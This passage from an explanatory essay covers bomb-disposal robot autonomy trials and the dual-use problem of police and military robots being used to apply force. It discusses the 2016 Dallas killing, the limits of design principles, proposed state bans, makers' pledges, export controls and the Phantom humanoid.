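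The experiment did not test judgement about a live device. The operators knew what the objects were and what to do with them, and after a clumsy grip they only had to try again. They never had to consider whether the cylinder was dangerous or better left alone. The robot also did not have to travel to the scene. The results therefore support letting a robot propose how to move its hands, but they provide no evidence about whether it should choose what to do to a bomb.

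### A humanoid fetches the bag

A year earlier, a team led by NASA had tried a complete bomb disposal call with Valkyrie, a humanoid robot with 44 joints. A small tracked robot may struggle on broken ground and be too small to open a car door, while a large one may not fit between parked cars. In *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response*, Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues (2019) had Valkyrie perform tasks that bomb technicians had helped choose. It had an hour to cross uneven blocks, squeeze through a gap about 50 centimetres wide, open a car door, take out a bag and shut it in a containment vessel without dropping it.

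From behind a curtain, the operator marked where the robot should go. Software planned each footstep, and the operator previewed the walk before approving it. For the robot to pick up an object, the operator lined up a stored model of the object with the robot's 3D view, and the robot then carried out a prepared sequence of arm movements.

The robot succeeded in 19 of 33 timed runs, fell in ten and got stuck in four. Jorgensen and colleagues blamed six of the falls on faulty readings from force sensors, and said they had since fixed the causes of the failures. A fall rate of 30 per cent is far too high for a machine that carries suspected bombs. Showing that a repaired robot falls less than once in 100 calls would take about 300 calls without a fall.

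The best complete run took 26 minutes and 49 seconds, and the robot stood still for 13 minutes and 14 seconds of it. During those pauses, the operator checked plans, moved the camera view, lined up models or waited for the software, which could take 10 to 40 seconds to plan a walk over rough ground. Better controls and faster planning could therefore save up to half the time without letting the robot make any decisions about the bag. The operator used a mouse, a keyboard and a flat screen, and the team expected virtual reality to help.

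In the four runs where the robot got stuck, the cause was a safety feature. The software stops the robot mid-walk when its movements stray too far from the plan, which is sensible if it has hit a car door. In these runs, the robot stopped while touching nothing and did not continue. Overriding the pause is usually safe, but the team ended the runs to find the fault. On a real call, the operator would need to be able to override the pause quickly and to know when overriding it is unsafe.

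### Recent trials and a new humanoid

In February 2025 the British government reported four days of trials by its defence laboratory. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation*, robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected homemade bombs and used tools to render them safe. Drones with AI looked for threats and watched the cordon for people. *Dogs of war*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, identifies one of the robots as Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics, and says that it positioned its tool quickly and accurately.

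Bomb disposal operators praised the technology, but the government published no success rates. The government described the door-opening as autonomous but did not say who gave the command to use the tools. Who gave that command matters more, because a robot that misjudges a door handle can try again, while a mistake with the tools may be impossible to correct.

In October 2026 Minerva Humanoids, a San Francisco start-up, presented a humanoid called Roger for bomb disposal and other dangerous work. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms by moving her own. Onboard software handles balance, walking and getting up after a fall. 24 Kanal's *Вместо сапера к взрывчатке отправится гуманоид Роджер* describes the company's example, in which Roger walks up to a suspicious drone, sets up X-ray equipment, scans the drone and then carries it to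 a protective container. The trained specialist remains responsible for the decisions.

Minerva says that it went from a concept to a walking robot, Roger, in five months, and that operators can learn to control the whole body within minutes. Learning the controls that quickly is less impressive than it sounds, because moving an arm around is much easier than doing delicate work with it. Minerva also argues that two hands can do jobs that a tracked robot with a single arm can't, which is reasonable, since people designed car doors and tools for two hands. Al Bayan's *بدلًا من البشر.. روبوت يقتحم مناطق المتفجرات والطاقة الخطرة* reports that the company has not published detailed figures on how much Roger can carry, how long its battery lasts, how fast it works or how accurately it handles objects. A bomb squad would also want to know how often it falls. Minerva has demonstrated the robot at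 a NATO bomb disposal centre in Slovakia, but 24 Kanal notes that this doesn't mean NATO is buying it.

### Delegating movement and delegating the decision

An operator can delegate movement, letting the robot work out how to reach a place or grasp an object. She can also let the robot decide whether, how and when to touch the device. The MIT robot, Valkyrie and Roger all take over some movement, but in each case a person decides what to do.

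There are good reasons to treat movement and the decision differently. A robot can show a planned movement on a screen before it starts, and testers can repeat a walk across rubble hundreds of times with no bomb present. Software is also better than people at some kinds of movement, such as keeping a two-legged robot upright. The decision is much harder to test and depends on facts from outside the robot. When a person makes the decision, someone can also explain afterwards why the team acted as it did.

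An operator can delegate some movements to a robot and control others directly. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the operator of a robot arm uses hand gestures to choose when it should finish reaching for an object and grasp it by itself. She can intervene at any time, and takes over again for work such as turning a valve. In *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024), operators tried a robot designed for searching drug laboratories and liked being able to adjust its autonomy. They felt more comfortable starting with remote control and adding autonomy than the other way round. Even when they drove the robot themselves, its software helped them spot rooms they had missed.

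Movement and decisions are harder to separate close to a device. At the German chemical plant, a jolt from the robot could have caused an explosion, so the way it drove could endanger the reactor. If Roger fell beside a bomb and got up without help, it might push a hand or knee into the bomb. A sensible rule would let a robot walk across the car park by itself but require approval for every movement within reach of the bag, including getting up. A safety filter could enforce that boundary, as long as the robot can locate the bag.

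A suggestion can also turn into a decision if the operator can't check it. A preview lets her check whether the robot's hand will close around a handle, but a label calling an object harmless doesn't let her check whether the software is right. She should at least see the original pictures, and preferably form her own view before she sees the software's answer.

The hardest case is when the robot loses contact with its operator partway through the task. If it has not touched anything, it can stop or retrace its path. If it is holding a half-lifted bag, it has to either keep holding it or put it down, and both carry some risk. The operator can plan for a lost connection and decide what the robot should do before it leaves. If people were trapped near a device and time was short, she might even authorise the robot to finish without her. She would then be delegating the final action, but she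 would still have chosen the circumstances in which it was allowed.

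## Bomb disposal robots used as weapons

An operator with full control of a bomb disposal robot can use it to protect people or to kill someone. This is an example of dual use, which means that one machine can serve both a protective or civil purpose and a harmful or military one.

Some robots are dual-use by design, as when a company offers the same humanoid for factory work and for combat. Others are peaceful machines that someone modifies, for example by bolting a rifle to a four-legged inspection robot. A person can also do harm with an unmodified robot, such as by driving a heavy one into someone. A manufacturer can choose not to design weapons and can make its robots harder to modify, but it has little influence over an operator who misuses an unmodified one.

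### Rule 1 of the Principles of Robotics

Under the first of the five British rules from 2010, robots are "multi-use tools" that people should not design "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except for national security. In their commentary, Boden and colleagues compare robots with guns, which farmers use against pests, and with knives, which can spread butter or stab someone. They accept that a creative user could probably use any robot for violence. They also dropped a phrase that would have let makers and owners give robots "self-defence" capabilities, because they thought nobody should arm a robot to protect itself.

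Rule 1 works best against robots built as weapons for civilian use. A company that designed a security robot to shoot burglars would break the rule. A company that designed a robot for police to kill with would probably break it too, since ordinary policing is not national security.

The rule is weaker against a machine designed for two purposes. Its maker could say that combat is secondary to bomb disposal, and the rule gives no way to determine which purpose is primary. If the buyer is an army, the exemption probably applies anyway.

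If someone mounts a gun on a peaceful robot, the original designer has still followed rule 1. The person who mounts the gun has arguably designed a new machine whose main purpose is to hurt people, though a hobbyist may not think of that as design. Rule 1 concerns only design, so it doesn't cover a person who does harm with an unmodified robot. That person would break rule 2, under which people should operate robots within the law.

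One of the rules' authors worked at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which has a stricter policy. Its *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics* says the laboratory does not support work whose purpose is to harm humans "for any reason", so there is no exemption for national security. The laboratory can still consider defence and dual-use projects. Members report their research to its board, and nobody has to join a project they object to. The policy would easily allow work on a bomb disposal robot, but the laboratory could not control what a police force did with the robot ten years later.

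### The Dallas standoff

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old former Army reservist, opened fire on police at a protest in Dallas, Texas, killing five officers and wounding seven. The Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* reports that officers then cornered Johnson in a building and exchanged fire with him during a standoff that lasted hours. A negotiator reportedly tried to persuade him to surrender. Johnson talked of killing officers and said they would eventually find explosives.

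The police chief, David Brown, told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without endangering more officers. The team sent in a remotely controlled bomb disposal robot carrying an explosive, and the explosion killed Johnson.

Dallas police identified the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, but Popular Science's *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?* gives that name under a picture of another model, the Andros F6A. The discrepancy matters little here, because nobody disputes that people controlled the robot remotely.

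American police had used robots forcefully before the Dallas standoff. In *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (Halcli and Frazee, 2016), the strategist Peter Singer recalls that police in Tennessee used a robot in 2011 to fire tear gas into a suspect's mobile home. The home burned down, though the suspect escaped unharmed. Singer knew of no case before Dallas in which police had killed someone with a robot.

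### Why neither limit prevented the killing

The robot had a narrow task, but that task normally includes carrying and placing explosive charges, because bomb squads sometimes use them to destroy suspicious objects. In Dallas, officers used the robot to target a person. The case falls somewhere between modifying a robot and misusing an unmodified one, because officers improvised the weapon but the robot needed no new abilities.

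A manufacturer could narrow the task further with software that stops the robot from placing a charge near a person. This might prevent an accident. But a bomb squad would need to override it when a bomb is close to a trapped person, and a police force that had decided to kill could use the same override. After Dallas, no manufacturer can plausibly call this use unforeseeable, but the European rules on foreseeable misuse would not help because they exclude machines specially designed for the police.

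The robot also had very little operational autonomy. Scherer (2016) argues in *On Robot-delivered Bombs* that the legal responsibility was the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb by hand. Pete Blair, who runs a police training centre at Texas State University, told Halcli and Frazee that the usual chain of command applied. When a police sniper fires, the officer is responsible for the shot and the commander for the order.

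The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also saw Dallas as a different problem from autonomous weapons. Its *Explosives Used on US Police Robot to Kill* calls the term "killer robot" inappropriate for this case because humans appeared to control both the robot and the explosion. The group wants to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and does not seek to ban remotely controlled vehicles.

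There was no responsibility gap in Dallas, because the robot did what the police had decided it should do, and anyone could trace that decision to people who understood the machine. This didn't settle whether the decision was right. Human control protects people from a robot's mistakes, but it protects them from a human's decision only if someone else can stop it.

Clear responsibility also doesn't guarantee that anyone will face consequences. A grand jury declined to indict the Dallas officers, according to *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023). That decision may well have been correct, but the Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police, argues that American law shields officers in various ways from liability for wrongdoing. If so, a department could know who misused a robot and the victim's family might still receive no compensation.

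### Whether the police were justified

Brown said that police "saw no other option" and that the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger. Officers would have had to approach an armed man who had already shot twelve of their colleagues. On this view, the police were entitled to kill Johnson and the robot was the safest way to do it.

Several commentators compared the robot to a police sniper, who also kills from a distance. One expert cited by the Congressional Research Service said that when lethal force is justified, essentially any form of it is justified. American police policies generally allow lethal force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Scherer thinks the Dallas case met that standard. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes wide use of armed robots, accepted that killing with one might be appropriate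 in extraordinary situations.

The comparison with a sniper is reasonable but incomplete, because an explosion can injure anyone near the target. In 1985, Philadelphia police dropped two small bombs from a helicopter onto the house of a radical group, and the fire also destroyed 65 other houses, according to Popular Science. The ACLU points out that a weapon likely to harm bystanders can be unconstitutional even when lethal force is otherwise justified. The Dallas explosion killed only Johnson, so the risk to bystanders is mainly a concern for later cases.

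The time available may also differ. A sniper may have a second to act, while police who have time to prepare a robot may also have time to keep negotiating. The officers had cornered Johnson, which favours waiting, but he was armed, had been shooting at them and had spoken of explosives. The case for killing him depends largely on whether the police could have waited safely, which can't be determined by comparing a robot with a rifle.

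The police might also have sent the robot in with something less deadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, police robots had already delivered tear gas and flash grenades. Tear gas might not have stopped Johnson, and the fire in Tennessee shows that it carries risks. Still, Brown's claim that there was no other option needs an explanation of why tear gas would have failed.

### Whether remote force makes killing too easy

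Much of the concern about Dallas was about how police would act in future standoffs. Officers who face danger have a strong reason to wait and negotiate. If a robot removes the danger, they lose that reason and may kill someone who would have surrendered later. Scherer notes that people had already raised this worry about military drones, which let commanders order air strikes without risking a pilot.

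Distance might also affect judgement. The Policing Project warns that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. The ACLU adds that a remote operator sees and hears less of the scene and is more likely to misread it. A bomb technician using a robot also sees and hears less, but can usually send it back for another look before doing anything irreversible. In a standoff, however, the suspect may move or change his mind while the operator is looking.

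Scherer also gives the best argument on the other side. Officers who fear for their lives can panic and shoot someone who posed no threat, while an operator in a safe room has no need to shoot in self-defence. The argument is sound but probably applies to few cases. Panicked shootings tend to happen in sudden encounters, such as traffic stops, when nobody has time to fetch a robot. In a long standoff, the choice to kill is more likely to be deliberate rather than panicked.

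A robot should make some police killings harder to justify. If officers can stay behind cover and watch a suspect through a robot's camera, he is less of a danger to them, so they have less need to kill him. The effect depends on courts and commanders asking whether the police could have kept their distance, and not only whether the suspect was dangerous.

More than ten years later, Dallas appears to be the only case in which American police have killed someone with a robot. Carpenter knew of no other in February 2023, and the Policing Project reports none since. When New York City considered a ban in April 2026, CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* still used Dallas as its example. The count is uncertain because, according to Carpenter, no federal agency tracks such cases, but another such killing would almost certainly have made national news.

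This is fairly good evidence against the prediction that police would soon kill by robot routinely. It is weaker evidence about lesser force, which the ACLU expected police to overuse more because they would see less at stake. Police in Maine have twice used a robot with an explosive to destroy property during a standoff, without serious injuries. In 2024 the governor of California wrote that police sometimes use robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed people who have barricaded themselves in. These examples don't prove overuse, but they show that police have continued to use force remotely since Dallas.

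Drones may spread the practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in June 2026 that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. Its drones are meant to distract an attacker, crash into him or spray him with an irritant. The EFF objects that the public demonstrations used stationary mannequins, and that an attacker who shoots at a drone could hit children fleeing behind it.

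### Who may authorise force

Neither limit on the robot prevented the killing in Dallas, so many proposals restrict what people may use robots for. A city can let police keep their robots but specify when officers may use them to apply force and who must approve it.

In 2022, after a new state law required cities to set policies on military-grade police equipment, San Francisco's police department had 12 working robots. According to Carpenter, it asked for permission to kill with them when there was an imminent risk of death and no better option, citing the Dallas case and a 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas that left 58 people dead.

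In late November the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, backed the policy in the first of two votes. The EFF had warned of "mission creep", in which police start using equipment meant for extreme emergencies in everyday work. After a week of protest and a letter from 51 organisations, the board reversed itself and sent the proposal back to committee. The EFF describes San Francisco as the first city to ban its police from using robots for deadly force, but thinks the ban should also cover drones and less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray.

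Neighbouring Oakland had a similar dispute that autumn. Police officials raised the possibility of firing shotgun rounds from an attachment on the department's robots, then dropped the idea the next month after a public outcry.

The rule that San Francisco first approved would probably have allowed the Dallas killing, since the chief himself gave the order and said there was no alternative. Authorisation rules are better at stopping a junior officer who acts too quickly than a department whose leaders have decided to use force. They also let the people who want to use force decide what counts as a last resort. Scherer suggests the simpler approach of applying the same standard for lethal force whether or not an officer is present. That would prevent a looser rule for robots, but it wouldn't help if remote officers applied the standard less strictly.

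### Laws against arming robots

A legislature can instead ban armed robots and exempt bomb squads. For example, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' bill *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot equipped with a weapon, with at least 18 months in prison for a first offence. It would also forbid using any robot to restrain or criminally harass a person. The bill would exempt the armed forces and some defence contractors.

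The bill would let police use armed robots on explosives, and to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but it does not exempt force against a person. The Dallas operation would therefore have been illegal under it. One weakness is that an explosion meant to break down a door can also kill whoever is behind it, and police could say the door was the target. Athol Daily News (2026) described the exemption more broadly, reporting that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats.

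The bill also appears to have a drafting error. It allows training for destroying property but omits training for bomb disposal, so a squad might be allowed to use an armed robot on a real bomb but not to practise with it.

Each quarter, police would have to report every use of an armed robot, including the target and the reason, and the state would publish the reports once a year. This would give the public a full count of these uses in at least one state.

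The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the Senate. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the Senate would probably have to pass it before the formal session ended on 31 July. There is no sign that it did. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws in the United States protect people from police who use armed drones and robots.

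Police use has been the main point of dispute elsewhere. California's legislature passed a ban in 2024 that made no exception for the less-lethal methods police were already using, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it for that reason (*AB 2681 Veto Message*, California Governor's Office, 2024). An ACLU lawyer replied that both parties had agreed that "killer police robots" went too far (*Calif. Governor Vetoes Bill Prohibiting Weaponizing Police Drones, Robots*, Vince, 2024). That reply missed the governor's main point, since his message defended less-lethal robots. A ban on lethal force alone might have met his objection. A successor bill, *SB 93* (CalMatters, 2025), went to a Senate committee in March 2025 and was still there in spring 2026.

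In New York, a state bill would ban civilians from arming robots but let police use armed ones for bomb disposal and for destroying property in an emergency, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The New York City police already have a policy against arming robots, and in April 2026 a city council member proposed making that ban permanent and forbidding any use of a police robot that is likely to injure someone. The second part matters because a weapons ban would not cover an unarmed robot that an officer drives into a suspect. The Policing Project's model rule has the same two parts.

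A law that defines robots by their autonomy can fail to cover robots that people control. In 2025, North Dakota's legislature considered a bill to extend the state's rules on police drones to robots. An amended version, *Engrossed House Bill No. 1613*, defines a robot as a machine that works at least partly "without real-time human control". That definition might exclude a bomb disposal robot that an operator drives throughout, like the one that killed Johnson.

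### Makers' pledges and licence terms

Robot makers have also set limits themselves. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies published an open letter promising not to weaponise their robots. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* lists the others as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The maker of the Dallas robot was not one of the six companies.

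A pledge binds only the company that makes it, so Boston Dynamics' terms of sale also ban weaponising its robots. According to the ACLU of Florida, the company says it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms one. Losing the licence would be serious for a police force that needs updates and repairs for its four-legged robots. But the company can act only after it learns of the breach, and someone may already have died by then.

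Companies can also abandon limits they set themselves. The EFF reports that Adam Bry, head of the drone maker Skydio, said in June 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. Bry called it "misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them. This argument has some force because elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide what an army may do. But where no law exists, a company that drops its restrictions leaves the decision to each customer. Bry was talking about the military, but the EFF fears the same attitude will extend to the police, who are major Skydio customers.

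Boston Dynamics seems to prefer having a law. One of its lawyers testified for the Massachusetts ban in July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). The company has a commercial motive, because videos of armed robots frighten the public. Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) describes robot makers' support for such bans as part of a public-relations battle. That motive doesn't make the law worse, and a law would also bind competitors who never signed the pledge.

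### Controls on exports and transfers

Export controls limit who can obtain a dual-use machine. The EU's list of controlled dual-use goods includes remotely operated vehicles specially designed for disposing of homemade bombs, so a company needs authorisation to export one from the EU. A government can refuse if it expects the buyer to use the robot against civilians, but it has much less power to prevent that use once the robot has arrived. Export controls would not have affected the Dallas case, because the police there used an American robot.

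Transfers within a country offer a similar opportunity. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Department of Defense gave police 479 bomb disposal robots between 2006 and 2014. It suggests Congress could attach conditions to such transfers, or require police to have a written policy on robot use before they receive certain federal grants. According to Carpenter, the department removes any weapons before handing robots over. That helps with a robot built to carry a machine gun, but a bomb disposal robot has no built-in gun to remove and can still deliver an explosive.

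### Phantom, a humanoid for bomb disposal and combat

The robot in Dallas could place a charge, but it would have needed a special mount to fire a rifle. A humanoid with good enough hands could pick the rifle up. Foundation, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, is developing such a robot, called Phantom. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) describes the first version as about 175 centimetres tall and 79 kilograms. The company promotes it for reconnaissance and bomb disposal as well as combat.

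Foundation also leases Phantom to industry for $100,000 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, the robots have moved parts on and off racks in car manufacturing, and the company uses data from warehouses and shipyards to train them for war zones. The training is also dual-use, since lifting boxes in a warehouse helps prepare a robot to lift ammunition crates.

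Foundation has so far deployed about ten robots, though it once aimed to build 10,000 by the end of 2026. Its $24 million in Pentagon contracts pays for research and testing rather than a fleet of combat robots, according to 24 Kanal. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* describes the Phantoms in trials with the US military and in Ukraine as armed, but Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says the robots in Ukraine moved objects around.

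Foundation says a human will decide whether Phantom fires, while software handles movement. As in Dallas, a person would be responsible for each shot but could still make a bad decision.

Pathak argues that robots like Phantom could make war less destructive, because an army could send them into a building to find a particular target instead of bombing the whole building. This would be an advantage if the robots could reliably tell fighters from civilians in smoke, among rubble and under fire, but nobody has shown that they can. Commanders might also attack buildings that they would previously have left alone, since no soldier would have to go in.

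Phantom makes it harder to distinguish a modified robot from an unmodified one. Under the Massachusetts bill, a robot holding a rifle would presumably count as "equipped" with a weapon, but it would be legal if the rifle were in a locker beside it. Removing the robot's hands would make it much less useful to a bomb squad, which needs them to open car doors and unzip bags. Training the robot to use a weapon would not be much of a barrier either, if Pathak is right that Phantom will soon learn a task from a few human demonstrations.

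A bomb squad that buys a humanoid will own a machine that can physically handle a weapon, even if it is marketed for other uses. If someone removed a software block on picking up guns, a law that forbids police to injure people with any robot, armed or not, would still apply.
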